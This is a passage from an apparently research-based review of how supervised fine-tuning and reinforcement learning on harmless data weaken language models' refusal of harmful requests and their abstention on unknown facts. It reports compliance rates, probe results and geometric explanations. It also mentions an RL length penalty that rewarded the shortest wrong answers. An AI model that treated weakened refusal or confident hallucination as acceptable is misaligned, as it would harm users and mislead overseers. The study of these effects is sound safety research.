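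Cao and colleagues count a run as weakening refusal if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points. Across the seven main models, the instruction-style dataset Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. The other nine instruction-style runs raised harmful compliance by 2 to 10 points. Of the two task-style datasets, MedQA never weakened refusal by this standard, and GSM8K did so only in OLMo-2-13B. Both slightly lowered harmful compliance in Gemma-3-12B. Training all the parameters weakened refusal more than LoRA did, leaving harmful compliance between 41% and 84% after training on instruction-style data.

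The random seed also made a large difference. Three LoRA runs of Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca that differed only in seed had harmful compliance rates of 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8%. A typical gap between seeds was 5 percentage points.

Qwen3-1.7B, like OLMo-2-13B, is an exception to the split. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, a judge rated the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5. LoRA training on 100 random GSM8K problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.63, while 100 random Alpaca examples raised it only to 2.68. Llama-3.2-3B scored higher after Alpaca than after GSM8K, but neither dataset did much harm. The split describes most models well, but it doesn't guarantee that training on mathematics is safe for a particular model.

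### What survives when refusal weakens

A model that answers a harmful request may no longer detect the harm, or may detect it and answer anyway. To distinguish these cases, Cao and colleagues used probes, which are linear classifiers that score how harmful a request looks from the model's internal state. They fitted the probes to each original chat model on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned copies. This tests whether the information about harm still has the same form as before, whereas refitting the probes to each copy would show only that the information exists somewhere.

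They read the internal state at two points. One is the last token of the user's request. The other is the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows a request and marks the start of the model's turn. The model computes the first token of its answer at this second point. At each point, the separation between harmful and harmless requests is

$$d' = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}},$$

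where $\bar{s}$ is the average probe score for a group and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread of scores within the groups. If the two groups were 10 spreads apart in the original model and 3.8 apart in the copy, retention would be 0.38.

At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a copy of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, median retention was 0.87 in the copies that kept refusal and 0.38 in those that lost it. Retention at the end of the template tended to be lower in models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

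In the original model, the bank-robbery request scored 1.02 at the end of the template, on a scale where 0 is that model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. The score fell to 0.52 after training on Alpaca but barely changed, at 1.01, after training on GSM8K.

These probes were almost perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the copies that had lost refusal retained a median of 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 at the end of the template. Some information about harm may therefore fade, though much less than the model's tendency to act on it. A probe can't show whether the model uses the information that the probe detects.

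The ease of restoring refusal supports the same reading. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch which requests are harmful. Forcing replies to begin with an apology, with no further training, also lowered harmful compliance, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

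The word "forgetting" therefore applies to the lost habit of refusing, but not to the knowledge behind it. If the damage occurs at the start of the answer, easy data could cause it just by teaching the model to begin answers differently. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) is consistent with this explanation, since it links greater safety loss to larger changes in the probabilities of the first few answer tokens.

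### Geometric explanations of the fragility

Two studies trace the problem to the geometry of the parameters. In both, a few directions of change have a large effect on safe behaviour. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* derives how quickly training could drift into those directions. For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$, the damage to safe behaviour is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta,$$

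where the matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's replies to safety prompts respond to movement in each direction. If training starts at right angles to the sensitive directions and then curves into them, the drift grows with the square of training time $t$. Damage grows with the square of the drift, so early in training

$$\text{damage} \gtrsim \lambda \gamma^2 t^4.$$

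Here $\lambda$ is the sharpness of the sensitive directions, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the slopes turn towards them. Doubling the length of a very short training run would multiply this lower limit by 16.

The fourth-power law applies only near the start of training. In the runs of Cao and colleagues that weakened refusal, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50 and 22 after 200, so most of the increase came early. This neither contradicts nor confirms the law, which concerns probabilities rather than the share of requests answered.

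Difficulty could matter in this account because the turning depends on the gradient as well as the curvature, and hard examples tend to produce larger gradients in SFT. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* does not test this, but it does test whether the overlap between a model's parameter changes and the sensitive directions matches the harm done. After full fine-tuning, the overlap was larger for most of the damaging datasets than for the others. After LoRA, there was no clear relationship, which limits how much of the table above the account can explain.

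*When Safety Routing Breaks* places the damage in the last layers of the network. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness on safety prompts rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer. Copying the final layer's state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This restoration is weaker evidence than it looks, because so little computation follows the final layer that its state almost determines the next token. Cao and colleagues found that models with and without weakened refusal began to differ much earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

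### Whether difficulty explains the difference between datasets

Cao and colleagues report neither pass rates nor starting losses, so readers can't sort their five datasets by difficulty for each model. Pass rate also has no clear meaning for most Alpaca instructions, because many different answers would be acceptable. Rough guesses about difficulty don't support it as the explanation. Medical exam questions are presumably much harder for an eight-billion-parameter model than school word problems, yet neither dataset harmed refusal much in most models.

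The datasets also differ in form. In the versions that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, the average answer has 676 tokens in Alpaca, 288 in GSM8K and one in ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Cao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which normally writes out its reasoning before answering, produced a complete block of reasoning in at most 50 of 676 answers after training on instruction-style data. The form of the data had changed how the model began its answers to all sorts of requests.

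Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured accuracy before and after training, which gives a rough indication of each dataset's difficulty. The table shows results in per cent for two Llama models. Science10k contains science questions with written reasoning, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. "Harmful" is the share of replies to harmful requests that a safety classifier marked as unsafe.

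| Dataset | Llama-3.2-1B: accuracy before / after | Harmful before / after | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy before / after | Harmful before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.7 / 35.8 | 9.4 / 11.2 | 45.9 / 68.5 | 5.1 / 6.9 |
| Science10k | 26.1 / 55.4 | 9.4 / 10.8 | 48.1 / 74.1 | 5.1 / 3.6 |
| ARC | 19.3 / 68.6 | 9.4 / 10.7 | 76.4 / 85.6 | 5.1 / 6.5 |
| BoolQ | 42.1 / 87.3 | 9.4 / 17.1 | 72.0 / 90.8 | 5.1 / 7.8 |

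Harm did not increase with difficulty in either model. The smaller model became most harmful after training on BoolQ, where its initial accuracy was highest. Large gains on a new task did not require a large loss of safety, since the larger model gained 26 points on Science10k and became slightly safer.

However, the starting scores are an unreliable guide to difficulty. The smaller model scored 19.3% on ARC, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, and 42.1% on yes-or-no questions. It must often have given answers in a form the scoring program did not accept, so some of the apparent difficulty comes from an unfamiliar answer format.

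### The same questions with different answers

Fraser and colleagues removed many of these differences in their experiment with rewritten answers. They used 14,624 examples from each dataset and ran every version with five different seeds. Training Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers did far less damage than training on the original ones. With the model's own answers to Dolly, refusal improved after the first pass through the data and ended only slightly weaker than at the start.

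Both versions used the same questions and training procedure, so these cannot explain the gap. The versions differed in how probable the target answers were under the model. The model's own answers usually have a low loss, even when they are wrong.

This suggests that unfamiliar answers cause the damage, and loss only partly measures unfamiliarity. An answer can have a high loss because of its wording, its layout or facts the model doesn't know, and these may not all affect refusal equally. The model's own answers are unlikely to have protected refusal by containing many refusals, because Fraser and colleagues used versions of the datasets without safety-related questions.

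The experiment does not support the idea that examples of middling difficulty protect refusal. Measured by loss, the model's own answers were the easy data, and training on them damaged refusal least. Fraser and colleagues did not test an intermediate set, such as answers from a closely related model, so data of middling difficulty could still do less damage than either extreme.

They describe the original answers as written by people, but an older OpenAI model generated the Alpaca data, as Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. The harm therefore doesn't depend on a human author. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already applied the idea by having the model first restate the training answers in its own words, which reduces both forgetting and the loss of safety.

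### Similarity between safety data and new data

Hsiung and colleagues studied a different kind of familiarity, how closely the new data resembles the examples that originally taught the model to be safe. They expected close resemblance to be dangerous, because a model that learned safety from a narrow range of examples might lose it when later training covers the same range.

Developers rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues built their own chat models. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations together with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. The safety examples were either the most similar to a later task, the least similar, or a random set, with similarity measured from a model's internal states. They then trained each model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies.

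| Safety examples and later task | Before the later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then Alpaca | about 7 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 5,000, then SAMSum | about 7 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 1,000, then Alpaca | about 22 | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 1,000, then SAMSum | about 22 | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |

The least similar safety examples gave the best result in every row, but they beat the most similar ones by only 3 to 7 points. In one row the random set did worst, which similarity cannot explain. The largest difference that Hsiung and colleagues report, 10.3 points, comes from runs that also mixed safety examples into the later training. The amount of safety data seems to matter at least as much. With all 7,700 safety examples, the share of harmful replies after training on Alpaca was 32.3%.

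SAMSum also complicates the split between instructions and tasks. It covers one narrow task, yet it weakened refusal nearly as much as Alpaca did. A summary has no single correct wording, so free-form answers may matter more than whether the data covers one task or many.

Format had a much larger effect than similarity to the safety data. In the models with 5,000 safety examples, training on 100 Alpaca examples that ask for lists raised the share of harmful replies to between 72% and 74%, far more than training on all 52,000 Alpaca examples did. Other methods, such as *DataShield* (2026), score individual examples for this kind of risk. Writing a list is rarely difficult for a chat model, so an experiment on difficulty would at least need similar proportions of lists in its easy, medium and hard groups.

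### Long reasoning and the nearest test of difficulty

Difficulty might matter more in data with long written reasoning, since hard problems tend to need long solutions. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, trained Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning, with answers that included long passages of thinking written by a stronger model. Harmful compliance rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model, while scores on most reasoning tests stayed about the same.

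Zhu and colleagues count the effect only if safety falls while reasoning holds steady or improves. They did not find it in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, in Gemma 3 4B or in Ministral 3 3B. They also did not find it when they trained the smallest Qwen model on MetaMathQA, which has shorter step-by-step solutions. The MetaMathQA case did not count because reasoning got worse, so it doesn't show that the model kept its refusal behaviour.

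Their probe results match those of Cao and colleagues. After training, one classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with about 98% accuracy, but a second, which had predicted whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues suggest that better reasoning pushes the model's internal states away from refusal. They found that the direction separating right from wrong solutions points slightly against the direction separating refusal from compliance, with a cosine of about −0.13. The seven-billion-parameter model did move away from refusal in the layers they examined. In the smaller model the shifts nearly cancelled out, although its harmful compliance rose by almost as much as the larger model's. Zhu and colleagues did not divide their data by difficulty.

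No known study keeps the task fixed, varies how difficult the examples are for the model and measures refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) comes closest. It reports that fine-tuning on mathematics made most of the models tested more misaligned, and that the effect tended to grow with the difficulty of the questions. This is evidence that hard data does more damage, but if the damage increases steadily with difficulty, easy data would be safer than medium data. The paper measures a "misalignment rate", which may differ from the rate of harmful compliance.

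The style of reasoning in the solutions may also explain part of that trend. All eight models became more misaligned after training on solutions with effort-saving shortcuts in their reasoning, while five of the eight became less misaligned after training on comparison solutions. If solutions to harder questions contain more shortcuts, the apparent effect of difficulty could come from those shortcuts.

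The missing experiment would probably work best with OLMo-2-13B and GSM8K. Training on GSM8K barely affects refusal in most other models, so there is little loss of refusal to compare across difficulty levels. In OLMo-2-13B it raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points, and the answers are easy to check. A researcher could group the problems by this model's pass rate, train on each group with several seeds, and compare refusal at equal gains in mathematics. Repeating the runs with the model's own correct solutions would help separate the effect of hard problems from the effect of unfamiliar answers, at least for problems the model sometimes solves.

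## Experiments with known, half-known and unknown facts

Research on honesty comes closer than research on refusal to testing the hypothesis. Several teams have sorted factual questions by how well a model already knows the answers, trained a separate copy of the model on each category, and checked what the copies still knew. In the original experiment, half-known and well-known facts were about equally safe to train on, and the harm came from facts the model barely knew or didn't know. However, these experiments mostly count wrong answers, and few test whether a model still admits when it doesn't know an answer.

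### Four grades of knowledge

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a common suspicion that teaching a model new facts through SFT also teaches it to hallucinate, or state false things as if they were true. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short factual questions, such as where a town is or who founded a company.

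To grade a question, the researchers gave it to the model in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen example questions and answers. For each prompt, they recorded one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. This gave 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.

| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
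|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% |

For example, the model correctly named Punta Gorda as the capital of Toledo District with some prompts but answered Belmopan with others, so the fact counts as MaybeKnown.

These grades do not match easy, medium and hard exactly, because MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts both count as medium by pass rate. The two grades had very different effects in training.

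### Training on one grade at a time

Gekhman and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on the same number of examples from each grade, and another copy on the natural mixture of grades. Training lasted 50 epochs, by which time every copy could reproduce its whole training set. The test questions concerned other facts, so the copies had to rely on what the model had learned before this training. The best stopping point came after 5 to 10 epochs. The table gives accuracy in per cent at that point and after all 50 epochs.

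| Training facts | All test facts: early / late | HighlyKnown test facts: early / late | MaybeKnown test facts: early / late |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 / 40.0 | 98.7 / 98.4 | 60.1 / 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 / 43.2 | 98.4 / 97.5 | 69.9 / 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 / 35.4 | 95.0 / 73.5 | 59.2 / 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 / 25.8 | 95.6 / 55.8 | 52.9 / 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 / 41.8 | 98.0 / 95.5 | 67.6 / 61.7 |

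After long training, the copy of the model trained on half-known facts had the best overall accuracy, 3.2 points higher than the copy trained on well-known facts. Most of that lead came from better answers to other half-known questions. On the facts the model had known best, the copy trained on well-known facts was ahead by less than a point. Lu and colleagues found much the same pattern with images.

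The damage began with WeaklyKnown facts. After training on them, the model lost about a quarter of its best-known facts. If an experimenter put every question with a pass rate between 0 and 1 into one medium group, medium data could therefore appear safe or harmful, depending on how many WeaklyKnown facts the group contained.

The natural mixture did surprisingly little harm, even though more than half of it was WeaklyKnown or Unknown. The copy trained on it scored 95.5% on the best-known facts, whereas it would have scored about 79% if each grade had done damage in proportion to its share. The effect of hard facts evidently depends on what else is in the training data.

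### Why stopping early helps

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, it had learned most of the known facts in its training set but only a few of the unknown ones. The copy trained on unknown facts scored 95.6% on the best-known facts when training stopped there, compared with 55.8% after 50 epochs.

Gekhman and colleagues checked this by removing the unknown facts from mixed training sets. Removing them made almost no difference if training stopped early but raised accuracy considerably if it ran for 50 epochs. They then fitted a linear model to the results after every epoch:

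$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts the model has learned to answer so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the set is known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. Learning all the unknown facts as well lowers it to 36.4%. The formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. For kinds of question that did not appear in training, the coefficients have the same signs but are smaller in magnitude, at 3.2 and −3.0.

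Early stopping works here because it ends training before the model has learned the new facts. That suits a developer who only wants to teach a format for answering questions, but not one who wants the model to learn those facts. It also doesn't satisfy the condition of equal gain on the new task.

### Repeating the experiment with open models

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, ran a similar experiment with Llama models. They used 21 templates to turn each fact into incomplete sentences, had the model complete each sentence ten times, and sorted the facts into five levels of knowledge by the share of correct completions. They then trained on 1,920 facts from a single level for one epoch. The table shows accuracy on new questions about the same topics. The overall figure weights the five levels equally.

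| Right completions of training facts | Llama-3-8B: overall / best-known facts | Llama-3-70B: overall / best-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 / 83.5 | 40.8 / 72.1 |
| Up to 25% | 52.7 / 84.2 | 51.0 / 79.5 |
| 25–50% | 57.5 / 90.7 | 54.9 / 85.9 |
| 50–75% | 55.2 / 91.7 | 54.1 / 88.5 |
| Over 75% | 53.9 / 93.2 | 51.8 / 89.8 |

The middle level again gave the best overall accuracy. But the better the model knew the training facts, the more of its best-known facts it kept, so easy data was safest by this measure. Its advantage over the middle level was 2.5 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger one. On questions about other topics, the advantage fell to about half a point or less.

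Ye and colleagues also measured how far training moved the smaller model's predictions on its best-known facts. With large training sets, the KL divergence from the starting model was greatest after training on the least-known facts, and accuracy fell as the divergence grew. This fits the account of Shenfeld and colleagues, although they measured divergence on the new task.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of known and unknown facts with two Qwen models and a Llama model. After training on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, the smallest model's accuracy on other well-known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

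Half-known facts were more fragile. The mixed training lowered accuracy on them from about 64% to 43%, whereas training only on well-known facts left it at about 60%. However, training only on well-known facts cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 15% to 4 or 5%, while the mixed training left it almost unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on well-known facts helps the model recall firmly stored facts but makes weakly stored ones harder to retrieve.

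### Why unknown facts do harm

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model might be learning to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Kaplan and colleagues proposed instead that new facts interfere with similar old ones. To compare the two explanations, they made up places and taught a model which country each one belongs to. Some of the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model knew nothing about either kind at first and learned both completely.

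Teaching the model a million facts about invented places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about places named with codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell further when the model's internal states for the invented places were more similar to those for real places. The loss was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of partly scrambled name, and 10.3 for realistic names. If the model had learned a general habit of answering without support, the harm should have been similar in every case. However, it could have learned to guess only when a name looked like a code, so the experiment doesn't entirely rule out a habit.

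Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's memory as a table of links between subjects and answers. In this account, the chance of forgetting an old fact falls as the following ratio rises:

$$\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}, \qquad S = \sum_j \rho_j^2.$$

The margin $m$ is the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer before training, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the internal state, and $\rho_j$ is the overlap between the old subject and the $j$-th new one. Half-known facts presumably have small margins, which would explain why the model forgets them first. The damage done by new facts depends on overlap as well as difficulty, so it can differ greatly between two sets that are equally unknown.

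How unknown facts are spread across the training set also matters. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They first taught a small Qwen model some of these people's details, which made those facts known, and then fine-tuned it on questions about them. When they replaced every fact of one type, such as all the universities, with facts about unfamiliar people, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. It also fell on the other three types and on real-world questions.

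Dang and colleagues then replaced only some of the known facts of one type with unknown ones. When the remaining known facts of that type stayed in the training set, accuracy declined slowly until unknown facts dominated. When the remaining known facts were removed, even a small number of unknown ones did severe damage. This may be why Gekhman and colleagues' natural mixture was so much safer than unknown facts alone. It also means that an experiment that trains on each difficulty group separately could exaggerate the harm hard examples do in ordinary mixed data.

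The cause may be a change in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier words in the text. The model's attention to the person's name in the question fell after training on unknown facts. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of that attention and reduced the errors.

### Wrong answers and lost abstention

All these experiments count wrong answers to questions that have an answer, most of which the model could answer before the training. Such an error means the model has lost knowledge or access to it. It isn't a lie, because the model may have no better answer available, and it doesn't show that the model has lost the habit of abstaining. The training examples always gave an answer, and most of the models were base models that nobody had taught to abstain.

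Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the loss of abstention in a chat model in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was much more likely to make up answers to questions with false premises. Sixty updates on examples of abstention restored much of the lost behaviour. A linear classifier fitted to the original model also still separated answerable from unanswerable questions when applied to the fine-tuned one. This resembles Cao and colleagues' finding that a model can detect harm and still comply. However, the classifier may only be detecting that questions with false premises look odd, in which case it may not detect ignorance of ordinary facts.

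Shi and colleagues also trained the model on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. After training, the model answered 31% of the HotpotQA test questions correctly and 10% of the medical ones, which suggests the medical questions were harder for it. On five tests of abstention, it averaged 52 out of 100 after HotpotQA and 57 after MedMCQA. The harder dataset therefore did no more damage on average, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, and the study did not vary how well the model knew the training facts.

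### Matching the training answers to what the model knows

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether training on known facts protects abstention. It studies knowledge-aligned SFT, which removes from the training answers any claim the base model doesn't already know. The best method in the paper, Recall Rewrite, splits an answer into single claims, and a second model writes five questions about each. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get one that contradicts it. The second model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with an abstention if too little remains.

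To isolate the effect, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims among the factual claims in the training answers. They kept the same prompts and the same 302 examples of abstention out of 2,079 training examples. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each version of the data, then asked each trained model to describe 500 varied subjects and write biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in training answers | Varied subjects: abstentions / supported claims | Biographies: abstentions / supported claims |
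|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 / 84.7% | 214 / 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 / 78.7% | 13 / 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 / 79.0% | 4 / 39.1% |

After training on the same 302 examples, the model abstained on 214 biographies when all the other training answers contained only known claims, but on 13 when half the claims were unknown. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) offers an explanation. It reports that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions mimic the responses given to unfamiliar examples in its training data. If some of those examples have confident answers, the model learns to answer unfamiliar questions confidently.

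In this experiment, the easy data was best for abstention. The result does not answer the question about medium difficulty, because the 50% version mixes known and unknown claims and has no separate group of half-known ones. The experiment also shows how a base model learns to abstain, which may differ from how a chat model loses that behaviour.

Becker and colleagues also compared Recall Rewrite with ordinary SFT on unanswerable questions. Each test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the share of answerable questions on which the model wrongly abstained can be calculated from the reported precision and recall.

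| Test | Abstained on unanswerable: ordinary / Recall Rewrite | Abstained on answerable: ordinary / Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% / 64% | 12% / 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% / 66% | 12% / 27% |
| Real questions with a made-up noun | 51% / 79% | 24% / 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model abstain more often on both kinds of question. The share of questions it handled correctly rose by 3.8 and 2.6 points on two of the tests and fell by 1.8 points on the one with false premises. The model therefore mostly became more cautious and improved only slightly at telling the two kinds of question apart. In the main biography test, the number of supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly reports that removing unfamiliar knowledge makes answers more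 truthful but less helpful.

Training a model only on facts it already knows does not teach it to abstain. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), models trained this way never replied "I don't know", because none of their training examples contained that reply.

Gekhman and colleagues tried keeping the unknown questions but changing their answers to "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, a model trained on the original answers and stopped early answered 43% of the test questions correctly and 57% wrongly. A model trained on the changed answers got 36% right and 22% wrong, and abstained on the rest. After 50 epochs, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8%, while the other model's accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Hard questions therefore did much less harm when the model learned to abstain on them.

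A developer who needs to teach new facts can add examples of abstention to the training data. When *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) raised the share of these examples from 10% to 50%, the abstention rate increased by nearly 53% and accuracy on questions fell by 6.2%. However, *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to abstain still answered too many unanswerable questions about dates and periods. Kirichenko and colleagues found that RL can also weaken abstention.

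Some wrong answers are harder to replace with abstention than others. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated errors that draw on a strong association with the subject from errors that don't. A model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the name and the city often appear together, but give a random city for an obscure person. After abstention training, the model abstained on 82% of the errors without such an association but only 33% of those with one. The model's internal states were almost the same for associated errors as for correct answers. Both kinds of error can fall into the Unknown grade, so that grade doesn't show how easily a model can learn to abstain on a question.

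### Known facts and overconfidence

Known facts can harm another part of honesty, which is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, measured it with the expected calibration error. They sorted a model's answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

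Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $n$ is the total. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.2.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on equal-sized sets of multiple-choice science questions with six ratios of unknown to known material. Calibration was best with only unknown questions and got worse as the share of known ones grew. With known questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and the model's confidence was also better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

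The data that best preserves a model's knowledge may therefore make it overconfident. Half-known facts might be a reasonable compromise, but Wang and colleagues did not test them separately. Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another, so it is not a dependable remedy.

Stopping early may help with both problems. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found across several models that later training added little accuracy but greatly increased calibration error. A gentler learning rate alone may not be enough. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary SFT in one setting worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and correctness, by 14.7 points. When the learning rate was adjusted to the loss, the score still worsened by 9.1 points.

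## Reinforcement learning as an indirect test

Most RL on mathematics and programming trains models mainly on problems of middling difficulty, because problems that a model always or never solves barely change it. If such problems protected safety behaviour in general, models trained this way should keep both refusal and abstention. In the two most relevant studies, refusal largely survived but abstention almost disappeared. The training rewards explain this difference better than problem difficulty does.

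### How RL concentrates on problems a model sometimes solves

This concentration is automatic in group-based methods such as GRPO, but developers can also filter the problems. Bae and colleagues tested filters based on each problem's pass rate during training. A balanced filter might keep problems with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, while a skewed one removes only the easy or only the hard problems. DAPO, a widely used method, drops every group in which the answers are all right or all wrong and samples new problems to replace them.

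When the reward depends on anything besides correctness, an RL run may no longer learn mainly from medium-difficulty problems. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K with a penalty of up to 0.3 for long answers. Wrong answers to the same problem then earned different rewards, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these differences produced full-sized updates that favoured the shortest wrong answer. Accuracy fell from about 72% to 8% without a filter, and to 4% with a filter based on the total reward. With a filter based only on correctness, it rose to 75%. Yu did not measure refusal or honesty.

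### Refusal after RL with checkable rewards

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after RL in which a program checked mathematics answers or code. They gave each model 1,418 harmful requests from five collections, covering hate speech, polarising topics, physical danger and other harms. One classifier scored the replies for harm from 0 to 4, and another labelled each reply as harmful or not. They also tested two models that other teams had trained with SFT on mathematics.

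On average, harmful compliance fell by 3.2 points after RL and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. The average harm score barely changed after RL (−0.02) but rose by 0.83 after SFT.

The RL average combines very different starting models. The table pools the five collections, weighting each by its number of requests. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and all figures are percentages.

| Starting model | Training | MATH500 accuracy: before / after | Harmful compliance: before / after |
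|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RL, mathematics | 64.6 / 78.2 | 26.0 / 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 63.6 / 80.2 | 59.8 / 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 63.6 / 57.8 | 59.8 / 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 77.2 / 76.2 | 14.5 / 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, programming | not reported | 14.5 / 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 81.6 / 82.2 | 9.8 / 13.8 |
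| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 81.6 / 93.2 | 9.8 / 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 81.6 / 91.6 | 9.8 / 44.1 |

The average fall comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that complied with most harmful requests to begin with and so had little refusal to lose. In the three RL runs that started from a chat model, harmful compliance rose by at most 4.0 points. Most of the rise in the 32-billion-parameter model came from the largest collection, where harmful compliance went from 9.9% to 15.7%, more than sampling error is likely to explain. RL therefore did some damage, but much less than SFT.

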